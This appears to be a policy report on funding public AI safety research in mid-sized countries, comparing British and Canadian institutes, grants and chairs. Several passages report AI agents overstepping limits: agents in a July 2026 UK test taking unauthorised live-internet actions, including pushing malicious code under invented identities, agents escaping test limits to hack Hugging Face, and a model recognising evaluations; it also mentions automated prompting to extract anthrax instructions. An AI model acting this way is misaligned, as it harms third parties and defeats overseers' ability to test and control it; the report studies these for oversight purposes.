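# How a mid-sized country can size and allocate public AI safety research

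## What public AI safety research capacity is and what a government decides

Public AI safety research capacity is the people, computers and access to AI models that a government pays for to find out how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs and mostly based in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Every other government has to deal with the effects of models made by foreign companies. If it wants its own assessment of the dangers, it must decide how many researchers to fund, at what cost, and which organisations should employ them.

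At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models, including deliberate misuse and problems of control. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they undertook to develop "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". A smaller group of leaders met on the second day. According to the chair's record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they planned to invest in public testing and safety research "depending on their circumstances". Nobody named a sum. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same summit.

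At the next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which welcomed the new institutes and announced an ambition to link them in a network. The statement was annexed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). The declaration expresses support for institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", so a country can fulfil it by funding research grants without creating an institute. Ten members launched the network in San Francisco that November with a mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024). They included Kenya, which had not backed the Seoul text, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety"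 from the name and called the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

### What counts as AI safety research

The widest definition of AI safety research covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds something like this definition throughout the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, finds that their recurring terms cover trust and accountability, the safe control of machines in uncertain surroundings, and cybersecurity. Under this definition, a robotics group that keeps drones from hitting people is doing AI safety research, and a ministry could report a large national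 effort by counting such existing groups, without funding any new posts.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, draw a tighter line, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries behind it. They count only technical research, and mainly research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. They sort it into four areas:

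- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, which covers methods for building systems that behave as specified;
- control, which means watching a system once it is in use and stepping in when needed;
- societal resilience, which prepares everyone else for the failures that get through.

A narrow definition of AI safety research, which excludes self-driving cars and policy research, is better for sizing a budget because it picks out work that existing robotics or transport programmes would probably not pay for. Governments still change the definition. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that Britain excluded bias and freedom of speech from its institute's remit when it renamed the institute in February 2025.

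Evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. It takes machine-learning engineers and experts in the harm being tested, such as biologists and hackers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they had an algorithm send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Work like this needs access to the model, computing power for the repeated runs and, for weapons topics, secure storage for the answers. The results also go out of date, because each new model needs new tests. Some models have also begun to detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw Claude 4.6 remark on this so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give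 reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It draws on people whom universities already employ. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes a call for proposals in fields including information theory, cryptography, computational complexity theory and cognitive science, with between £50,000 and £1 million available per project. The wide range makes sense because a complexity theorist needs little more than a salary, while a group that trains models to test an idea needs specialised processors, often for months.

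Policy advice turns such findings into something a minister can act on. It needs almost no equipment. Advisers come from the civil service, the security agencies or the law, and they must know enough to question an evaluator's result. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to evaluators with little money, which is to settle which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a cheap test. A government that hires only evaluators will have nobody to ask them which decision a test is for.

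### Institute, research council, chair

Public money reaches these people through three main channels. Arrangements vary from country to country, but the usual pattern looks like this.

| | National safety institute | Research council programme | University chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers | A ministry or public agency, sometimes a host university | Universities and research institutes | One university |
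| Who picks the topics | The director, within a remit from ministers | The council sets a theme, researchers propose projects, expert panels choose | The professor |
| How long the money lasts | From one budget year to about five | Usually three to five years per grant | Often five years or more, sometimes until retirement |

An institute is the only channel that can advise a minister within days of a new model's release. Developers can also give it unreleased models under agreed terms, and intelligence agencies can share secrets with it. The difficulty is matching industry pay. The New York Times reports that the British institute pays at most £145,000 a year, except to senior leaders, and that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. A government can build a new institute or add the task to an existing body. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute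 network, explained* (2024) suggests that new bodies gain speed and flexibility, while converted ones start with established procedures and expertise. Converted bodies can still move quickly. The same comparison notes that Singapore, which converted an existing centre, had tested a frontier model while the EU's AI Office was still looking for a head of its safety unit.

The money spent on an institute buys knowledge and advice, but the institute seldom has power over companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven of the twenty had a safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, and that governments had set up almost all of these bodies without authority to act on their findings.

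A research council can fund people who would never join the civil service, and its grants train doctoral students as well as producing papers. It is poorly suited to urgent work, because writing the call, reviewing the proposals and making the awards can easily take a year. A chair gives the field a permanent place in a university where students can find it, but it depends on one person. The appointment lasts even if that person turns out to be a bad choice, and the government has little say over the research once the professor has started.

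The channels also overlap. The AI Security Institute does research in-house and mobilises more than £15 million in grants for outside teams, so part of the "institute" money pays university salaries and could be counted twice in national totals.

### What each level of model access allows

What researchers can study depends heavily on the depth of their access to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates depth of access from two other things an outside tester needs: time, and information about how the developer built and tested the model.

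Anyone can open an account and use a model through its public interface. This is enough to study how the released product behaves toward users, how well it works in Norwegian or Korean, and whether users can get around its refusals. It is a poor way to learn the worst the model could do, because the developer's safeguards hide the full extent of its abilities and usage caps may keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a sound statistical result. This testing also can't begin until the model has been released to the public.

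Researchers can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and study or modify it as they like. They can look for signs of deception in its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it handles a text. They can also retrain it to see whether its safeguards come off, or test whether a method for deleting dangerous knowledge works. Charnock and colleagues call this depth of access "white-box", and in January 2026 they found that outside evaluators had used it on open models but had not yet piloted it on closed ones. The drawbacks are that researchers need computing power to run the model and that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability in question, according to Bengio and colleagues.

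Early access means that a developer lets outsiders test a model before release. With basic "black-box" access, testers send prompts and read the answers. The developer may also give them a version that was not trained to refuse requests, switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs, and show its written reasoning. These tests let a government find out how a new model could help attackers before they have it. Deeper "grey-box" access adds the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which give firmer estimates from fewer runs. It also lets testers retrain the model on their own data, which can reveal hidden abilities. Time is often the tightest limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that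 testers given one to three weeks often find only the obvious weaknesses.

So these levels of access can't be ranked in a single order, because open weights let a researcher examine all of a somewhat older model, while early access lets an evaluator examine a little of the newest one. Any government that can pay for the computing can use open weights, but developers decide who gets early access. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times.

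### Which countries are mid-sized

Schwab and colleagues call countries in this position AI middle powers, and define them by their place in the AI economy rather than by population or wealth. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model's creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. To qualify, published outside estimates must show that no developer headquartered in the country had trained a general-purpose model with 10^26 or more computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from a 2025 Californian law.

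Their sample extends to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru because they study lawmaking. To use a research budget, a country also needs laboratories and trained people. For planning research, then, a mid-sized country is one that passes their test and has a developed research system.

France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the computation threshold, so the two countries stay in the sample. The United Kingdom is also in the sample because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, has a parent company in California. Britain is an awkward model for the other countries, since few of them have a frontier lab's staff so close to government. Norway and the Netherlands are not among the twenty, but they fit the definition because no company in either is known to have trained a model near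 the threshold. The test's weakness is that it measures computation rather than ability. A country would still count as mid-sized if a company there built a leading model with computation below the threshold.

### Reading a budget or a staff figure

Readers misread published figures on safety research in a few common ways, most often by comparing a total for several years with a budget for one. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that £360 million of government money, about US$480 million, backed Britain's AI Security Institute, while its American counterpart would receive about US$10 million "this year". The British institute gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, so the £360 million would last about five and a half years. At the same exchange rate, its annual funding is US$88 million, roughly nine times the American figure. Dividing the two figures in the newspaper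 report would give a ratio of 48.

The problem is worse in comparisons of several countries. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey lists US$10 million for one year in the United States, C$50 million over five years in Canada, a S$50 million set-up grant from 2022 in Singapore, and €46.5 million that the EU reallocated from existing budgets. Only the American and Canadian sums convert cleanly into annual figures, with Canada's coming to C$10 million. The survey describes British funding in one place as £100 million "secured until 2030" and in another as an initial investment of over £100 million plus a promise to maintain the 2024/25 level of yearly funding until 2030. If the £100 million in the first version is spread over six years, Britain seems to spend about £17 million a year, a quarter of what the institute now reports.

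Staff numbers need the same care. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, with separate policy, operations and strategy teams, whereas The New York Times gives "roughly 100 employees" in total. Elsewhere, the usual mistake is the opposite one of counting a body's entire payroll, including lawyers and event organisers, as researchers. A professor who spends one day a week on safety may appear on a web page as one name, but is only 0.2 of a full-time equivalent (FTE), the unit that counts one person's full-time work for a year. An institute may also use resources outside its budget. The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it shares with other researchers.

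The label on a funding package can also mislead. In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million for AI, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a package to spread AI's benefits, grow British AI firms and protect the country from threats. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes all of it as security money. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) gives a breakdown that includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a fifth of the headline figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the £120 million as additional money, but comparing it with the £66 million a year requires knowing how many years it covers.

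## United Kingdom: the institute that others use as a yardstick

The extra £120 million is hard to interpret because three other figures for the AI Security Institute's budget were already public: £100 million, £240 million and £66 million a year. Each comes from a different announcement, and only the £66 million covers a stated period. The figures can be reconciled with some inference.

### Reconciling the budget figures

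In April 2023 the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. That November the government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Since the taskforce already had funding for 2024–25, the £100 million presumably covered two financial years, at about £50 million each.

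The £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) lists it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan and gives no separate period for it. The Treasury set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets, which include research, for four. The £240 million is more likely to cover four years than three, because the founding paper placed the institute's money within research and development spending, and the research settlement runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). That would be £60 million a year, close to the £66 million the institute reports. The £6 million gap could come from another budget line or from spending that varies between years.

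| Announced | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | Not stated; probably 2023–24 and 2024–25 | About £50 million |
| June 2025 | £240 million | Not stated; probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million (£80 million if three years) |
| On the institute's website, June 2026 | £66 million | One financial year | £66 million |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | £40 million if it runs from April 2027 to March 2030 |

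The year 2025–26 falls between the first two rows and is covered by the promise to repeat the 2024–25 amount. If the guess in the last row is right, the institute's budget will rise to around £106 million a year. If the Treasury spreads the money over five years, the budget will be nearer £90 million a year. Until the Treasury says how many years the money covers, £66 million is the safest figure to compare with other countries.

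Adding the four amounts would count some money twice, because the £66 million a year probably comes out of the £240 million. The £240 million and the £120 million happen to add up to £360 million, the figure The New York Times gave for the institute in May 2026. The match doesn't confirm the total, because the newspaper published its figure five months before the Treasury announced the £120 million.

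The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that in July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Tracking the institute's funding from then on requires a different set of accounts.

### Hiring from the top down

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technical team had more than 30 people by May 2024. DSIT's progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), put the team at over 100 in January 2026, and the department repeated that number in July. "Over 100" is a minimum, so these figures don't show whether the team grew during 2026.

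The figure of 100 also leaves out the policy, operations and strategy teams, whose size the AI Security Institute's public profile does not give. Dividing £66 million by 100 would therefore overstate the cost of a researcher.

Hogarth recruited senior people first. Within a year the institute had Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a research director, alongside the academics Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such names matter more to a new public body than to an old university, because a new body has no track record for applicants to judge. Senior researchers can also interview machine-learning engineers, which generalist officials would struggle to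 do.

The government then built a team to recruit AI specialists and brought in recruiters from companies including X and Google DeepMind. DSIT credits this team with the institute's growth to over 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In May 2024 the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, to hire where most of the candidates live.

The institute had practical support from the prime minister, who announced in 2023 that the leading companies had pledged priority access to their models. By mid-2026, Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Computing power came more slowly. DSIT promised the institute priority use of the national AI Research Resource in November 2023, but the government did not launch the resource's flagship machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, until July 2025.

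Pay remains the weak point. The institute's normal ceiling of £145,000 a year, about $194,000 at the exchange rate of October 2026, is high for the British civil service. Many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at labs, but those packages often include shares that the employee receives over several years, so the total can't be compared directly with an annual salary. A $2 million package is roughly two and a half times the institute's ceiling if it is spread over four years, at $500,000 a year, and about ten times the ceiling if the lab pays that amount every year.

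The budgets are even further apart than the salaries. Reuters reported, in a story carried by KSEV Radio in October 2026, that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the previous year. The institute's £66 million would cover less than three days of those expenses.

### Early access without legal power

Developers give the institute unreleased models voluntarily. The companies had promised the taskforce access, and in the founding paper the government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute. In May 2024 a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. The institute had by then tested one frontier model before its release, though, and Hogarth's report that month described "real engagement" from the leading companies.

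By July 2026, DSIT had reported access agreements with the major frontier developers and tests of more than 30 advanced models. That total includes models the institute tested after release, so it doesn't measure early access. Some of the access is deep, since developers let the institute switch off the filters that normally block help with hacking. Google DeepMind has also signed a research agreement with the institute, but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents the government's February 2025 deal with Anthropic mainly as a plan to use AI in public services and scientific research.

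According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Those limits probably helped at the start, because a company risks less by admitting testers who cannot block a launch. They also mean that a worrying result may change nothing. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit a model for further tests.

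Wählisch also sees a conflict of interest. An institute that criticises a developer too harshly could lose its access, while the developer can cite government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found. He gives no example of a company cutting off access after a bad result, but the incentive is clear, and secrecy about results would make its effects hard for outsiders to see.

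Ministers have so far defended the voluntary system. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records one telling Parliament in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and that "that is why it has early access". Such respect depends heavily on particular people and can be lost when they leave. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister replied by describing its commitment to research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

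The question of voluntary commitments came up again in September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether such commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

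### Papers, software and a measured gap

The institute's research output is substantial for a body this young. It had 10 peer-reviewed papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. These counts show that the staff do respectable science, but not whether anybody acted on it. DSIT's progress update counts models and papers, whereas Wählisch would rather have an institute track how often an evaluation led a company to alter a model or helped an authority prevent an incident.

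Inspect, a software library for running evaluations, may be the institute's most useful product for other governments. The institute released it for free in May 2024, so a new testing team does not have to write its own.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So when a closed model shows a new hacking skill, a government may have about half a year to patch its systems before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap may be wider for other dangerous skills.

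### The July 2026 incident and the cost of supervision

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff had been running AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, against simulated computer networks, testing seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

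The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. More seriously, the institute had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, a gap that Scientific American also reported. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and general network monitoring detected it three days later.

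The clean-up took a lot of skilled work. Staff stopped all related tests, isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and cut internal access to the most capable models. Then they spent days reviewing the full set of runs. The institute is now adding live monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also auditing old tests for similar behaviour and plans a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

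A government that tests agents has to pay for this work, even though none of it yields a finding about a new model. The burden is heaviest for small teams, because live monitoring takes about as much engineering for ten tests as for a thousand. A small institute could avoid much of the cost by keeping its tests off the internet, but it would then learn less about what an attacker could do with the model. The UK institute already used tight network controls in its other evaluations, so the July failure gives little evidence about the cost of testing chatbots. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave elsewhere, because the conditions were so unusual.

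### Losing the chief scientist

In June 2026 Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, helped to found Resolution, a non-profit that competes with the institute for researchers. Resolution, which launched as Sequent, works on alignment, combining mathematical theory with experiments and using AI to automate much of the research. In its launch post, it named two other members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders and said that more of the team would follow. Its research directors report to Irving. Its main office is in Berkeley, California, though some staff work remotely from London and elsewhere, and it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years.

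The money followed in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the October exchange rate, the full grant is worth about £120 million, the same as the extra sum the Treasury announced for the whole institute three months after the grant. The funder took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, which is faster than most public budgets allow.

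This is a single case, and higher pay may explain only part of it. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit norms but will not match the shares offered by frontier labs. Its founders say they did not join a lab because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves too hard, and to pursue ideas that the labs neglect. They don't discuss why they preferred a non-profit to the government. The size of the computing budget, the freedom to choose topics and the move to California could all have influenced them.

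Several people left the AI Security Institute together, which is worrying for a government planning an institute. The team had run the Alignment Project, the institute's international grant fund, so the institute lost managers as well as researchers. Resolution plans to hire experienced people and does not currently intend to train beginners, which leaves universities and public bodies to pay for that training.

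British officials will still be able to read much of Resolution's work, since it intends to publish openly by default, even if they can no longer call Irving into a meeting. The institute can also still offer access to labs' strongest models, which Resolution may lack. The institute already has agreements to test such models, while Resolution's founders worry that labs will not share them with independent groups that lack serious security.

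### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The October 2026 package also created the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. HM Treasury promised the lab £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their models). Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will join as partners. The same biosecurity initiative includes a further £65 million for pathogen surveillance and medical countermeasures.

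Only £100 million of the laboratory's £300 million is cash. The other £200 million is the most that the companies will give in credits for model use, which can't pay a virologist or equip a secure room. That figure presumably reflects the companies' own prices, so the gift may cost them much less. It is worth £200 million to the lab only if the lab would otherwise have bought the same amount of model use. A national total should list the cash and the credits separately, with the period each covers once the government publishes one.

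The lab is also a borderline case of AI safety research. Using AI to spot an outbreak protects people whether or not AI helped cause it, so the work comes closest to what the Singapore Consensus calls societal resilience. Counting the whole £100 million as safety research would more than double Britain's apparent annual effort without adding anyone who studies how models fail. The credits also raise a question about independence, because the institute tests both donors' models and the government now has another reason to stay on good terms with the two companies.

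### Why the case transfers poorly

Other governments can copy Britain by hiring senior researchers first, employing specialist recruiters, using Inspect and building live monitoring before they need it. The two advantages that helped the institute most are much harder to reproduce.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its engineers can join the institute, and later return, without moving house. Former DeepMind staff have worked as research leaders and recruiters at the institute, and the company has a research agreement with it. Irving left the institute despite these advantages, and a government in Oslo or Canberra would have the harder task of persuading such people to emigrate for a public salary.

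Britain also moved first. When it launched the institute in November 2023, developers that wanted to show goodwill towards government testing had hardly any other options. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image" and that Britain coordinated their international network. A newcomer therefore approaches companies that already work with British and American testers. Each additional tester takes up a developer's staff time in the few weeks before a release and adds another place from which an unreleased model could leak. The British institute can also offer close links with GCHQ, because its interim director was GCHQ's chief AI officer, and few mid-sized countries have an intelligence agency of that standing. Such a country could match the institute's £66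 million a year and still not get most models before their public release.

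## Canada: a small institute, research grants and university chairs

Canada set up a small government office rather than trying to match the British institute. It gave more than half of the money to outside researchers and relied on AI professors whose posts it had been supporting since 2017. The safety budget is small and fairly easy to trace. The professors hold university chairs under one of the largest such programmes in AI, so Canada is also a good case for studying what chairs can and can't do for safety research.

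### Who receives the C$50 million

The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual funding. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute opened that November inside the federal industry department, with an office that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Two other bodies run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto, funds researchers who propose their own topics. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory organisation, carries out projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity.

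CIFAR's share is C$27 million. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, lists the agreement in its public *Grants and Contributions* record as running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Canada's financial year begins in April, so the "five years" are financial years, and the first had less than five months left when the agreement began. The expected results include new knowledge, collaboration and the retention of skilled people, but none has a numerical target, so it will be hard to judge in 2029 whether CIFAR delivered them.

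The other C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, stays within government. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes the office and the National Research Council's work but does not give the split of money between them. By then, the institute had started 13 projects with the council, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents.

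Neither that briefing nor CAISI's website, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, gives a staff number, and the budget allows only a rough guess. If an official or government scientist costs C$175,000 a year with pension and overheads (an assumed, not published, rate), C$4.6 million would pay for about 26 people, and fewer once the projects need computing. The number could be higher because the National Research Council may lend scientists whose salaries it already pays. In a comparison of national institutes by staff, Canada's entry is best left blank.

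It is also unclear how much testing the institute does. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that, when the institute opened, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. The 2025 briefing names only one developer, Cohere, as a partner. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told MPs that the institute was a step in the right direction but had a "very small budget" and no mandate to monitor autonomous agents, according to openparliament.ca.

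### What a C$100,000 grant pays for

CIFAR announced its first ten safety grants, called Catalyst Grants, in June 2025, fourteen months after the budget. Each provides C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A team that hired two people would have C$50,000 for each and nothing left for computing or travel. In practice, the grant probably pays for one full-time researcher and some expenses, or tops up the pay of two researchers partly funded by other grants.

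The institute can be this small because the universities already employ the professors. Each of the ten teams includes at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair holder, and eleven take part in total. Gauthier Gidel in Montréal is automating the search for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, also in Montréal, is working towards a monitor that could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Alán Aspuru-Guzik in Toronto is designing safety systems for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aeroplane's black box.

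One year is short for any of these. The professor may need months to find a postdoc, and a postdoc on a one-year contract has to start looking for the next job about halfway through. Such a grant suits a pilot study or a first attempt by someone new to the field.

In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, which are larger, longer-running teams. One studies AI-generated fake evidence in Canadian courts, and the other studies language models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts total funding for 2025 at C$2.4 million, across 12 projects and more than 55 experts. The ten Catalyst Grants took C$1 million of this, so the two networks presumably received about C$700,000 each.

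More than half of the first year's money therefore went to subjects not closely related to the loss of control and dangerous capabilities that the British institute studies. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, had urged the institute to focus on the most severe risks, those that countries can only address together. At the launch, Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, instead told Hemmadi that bias and disinformation needed urgent work, though the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. Her choice has a practical advantage for a country like Canada, since researchers can study fake evidence without access to unreleased models. But Canada's C$27 million is not comparable with a fund of the same size that pays only for alignment research.

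The programme's advisers also come from a small circle. CIFAR's safety research council includes representatives of Canada's three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), the programme took its first list of priorities from an international scientific report that Bengio leads. So the institutes help set priorities for money that goes largely to their own professors. A mid-sized country can hardly avoid this, because most of the qualified advisers are also likely applicants, but it could have foreign reviewers score the proposals.

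Two more awards followed in early 2026, according to the CIFAR headlines that accompany Davidson's article: C$1 million in February for a "global AI safety initiative", and just over C$1 million in March for work on social and technical problems in AI safety. The February award is probably the C$1 million that the Government of Canada (2025) had already promised for joint alignment research with Britain.

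With both included, CIFAR had committed about C$4.4 million by the end of March 2026. That was 16% of the C$27 million, after 32% of the agreement's term had passed. To use the rest by March 2029, CIFAR would have to commit about C$7.5 million a year, three times as much as in 2025.

The real gap may be smaller. Part of the C$27 million subsidises staff scientists who work on safety at the three institutes, and the project awards may not include their salaries or CIFAR's running costs. Some delay at the start is also normal, but the later the money goes out, the more of it has to go to postdocs and short projects. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, so a student who started in September 2026 would not finish before the agreement ended.

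### The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

Canada launched the world's first national AI strategy in 2017. The government initially provided C$125 million and added C$443 million in 2021, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). The strategy created the three institutes and recruits professors to them mainly through the chairs. CIFAR has C$162.2 million for the chairs. In May 2026 it committed the last C$24 million to 42 professors at nine universities, bringing the number of chairholders to 143, according to Hemmadi's *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (2026).

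A chair lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it. The May 2026 round averages about C$571,000 per professor, or C$114,000 a year. This is a better guide to the price of one term than the overall average of C$1.1 million (C$162.2 million divided by 143), which probably counts two terms for some holders.

| | Amount | Length | Average per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grant, 2025 | C$100,000 | One year | C$100,000 | Up to two postdocs |
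| Solution Network, 2025 | About C$700,000 (by subtraction) | Several years, presumably | Unknown | A research team |
| Chair, May 2026 round | About C$571,000 | Five years | C$114,000 | Part of a professor's salary and laboratory |

A chair provides C$114,000 a year, which isn't enough to pay for a senior professor, several students and computing. The money helps the university make the professor a better offer, and the university pays the remaining costs. A chair holder who also wins a Catalyst Grant nearly doubles this funding for a year.

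The institutes recruit the candidates, CIFAR awards the chairs, and the professors choose their own research. An institute's recruiting preferences therefore strongly influence which research the chairs support. Three-quarters of the May 2026 chairs went to people at Amii, whose chief executive had said it was looking beyond computer science for researchers who could bring AI into their own fields. Amii's new chairholders include a biologist, a cognitive scientist and a specialist in AI policy.

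The total of 143 includes holders who do not work on safety. Eleven holders work on Catalyst projects, and Hemmadi describes another, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, as working on AI safety. Those twelve are about 8% of the total. There may well be more, since a professor can study safety without a CIFAR safety grant. But safety is a sideline for some of the twelve, including Aspuru-Guzik, whose main field is chemistry. If all twelve spent one day a week on it, they would add up to 2.4 full-time equivalents.

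### Whether chairs keep researchers in the country

Canada created the chairs to attract and keep AI researchers, and the published evidence is mostly about attracting them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counted more than 120 appointments since 2017, including over 50 leading researchers recruited to Canada (*Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research*, 2025). It also ranked the chair holders third in the world for research impact per person, behind Google and a Max Planck institute in Germany. But a programme that picks successful scientists would score well on impact even if it did not change where they lived or what they wrote.

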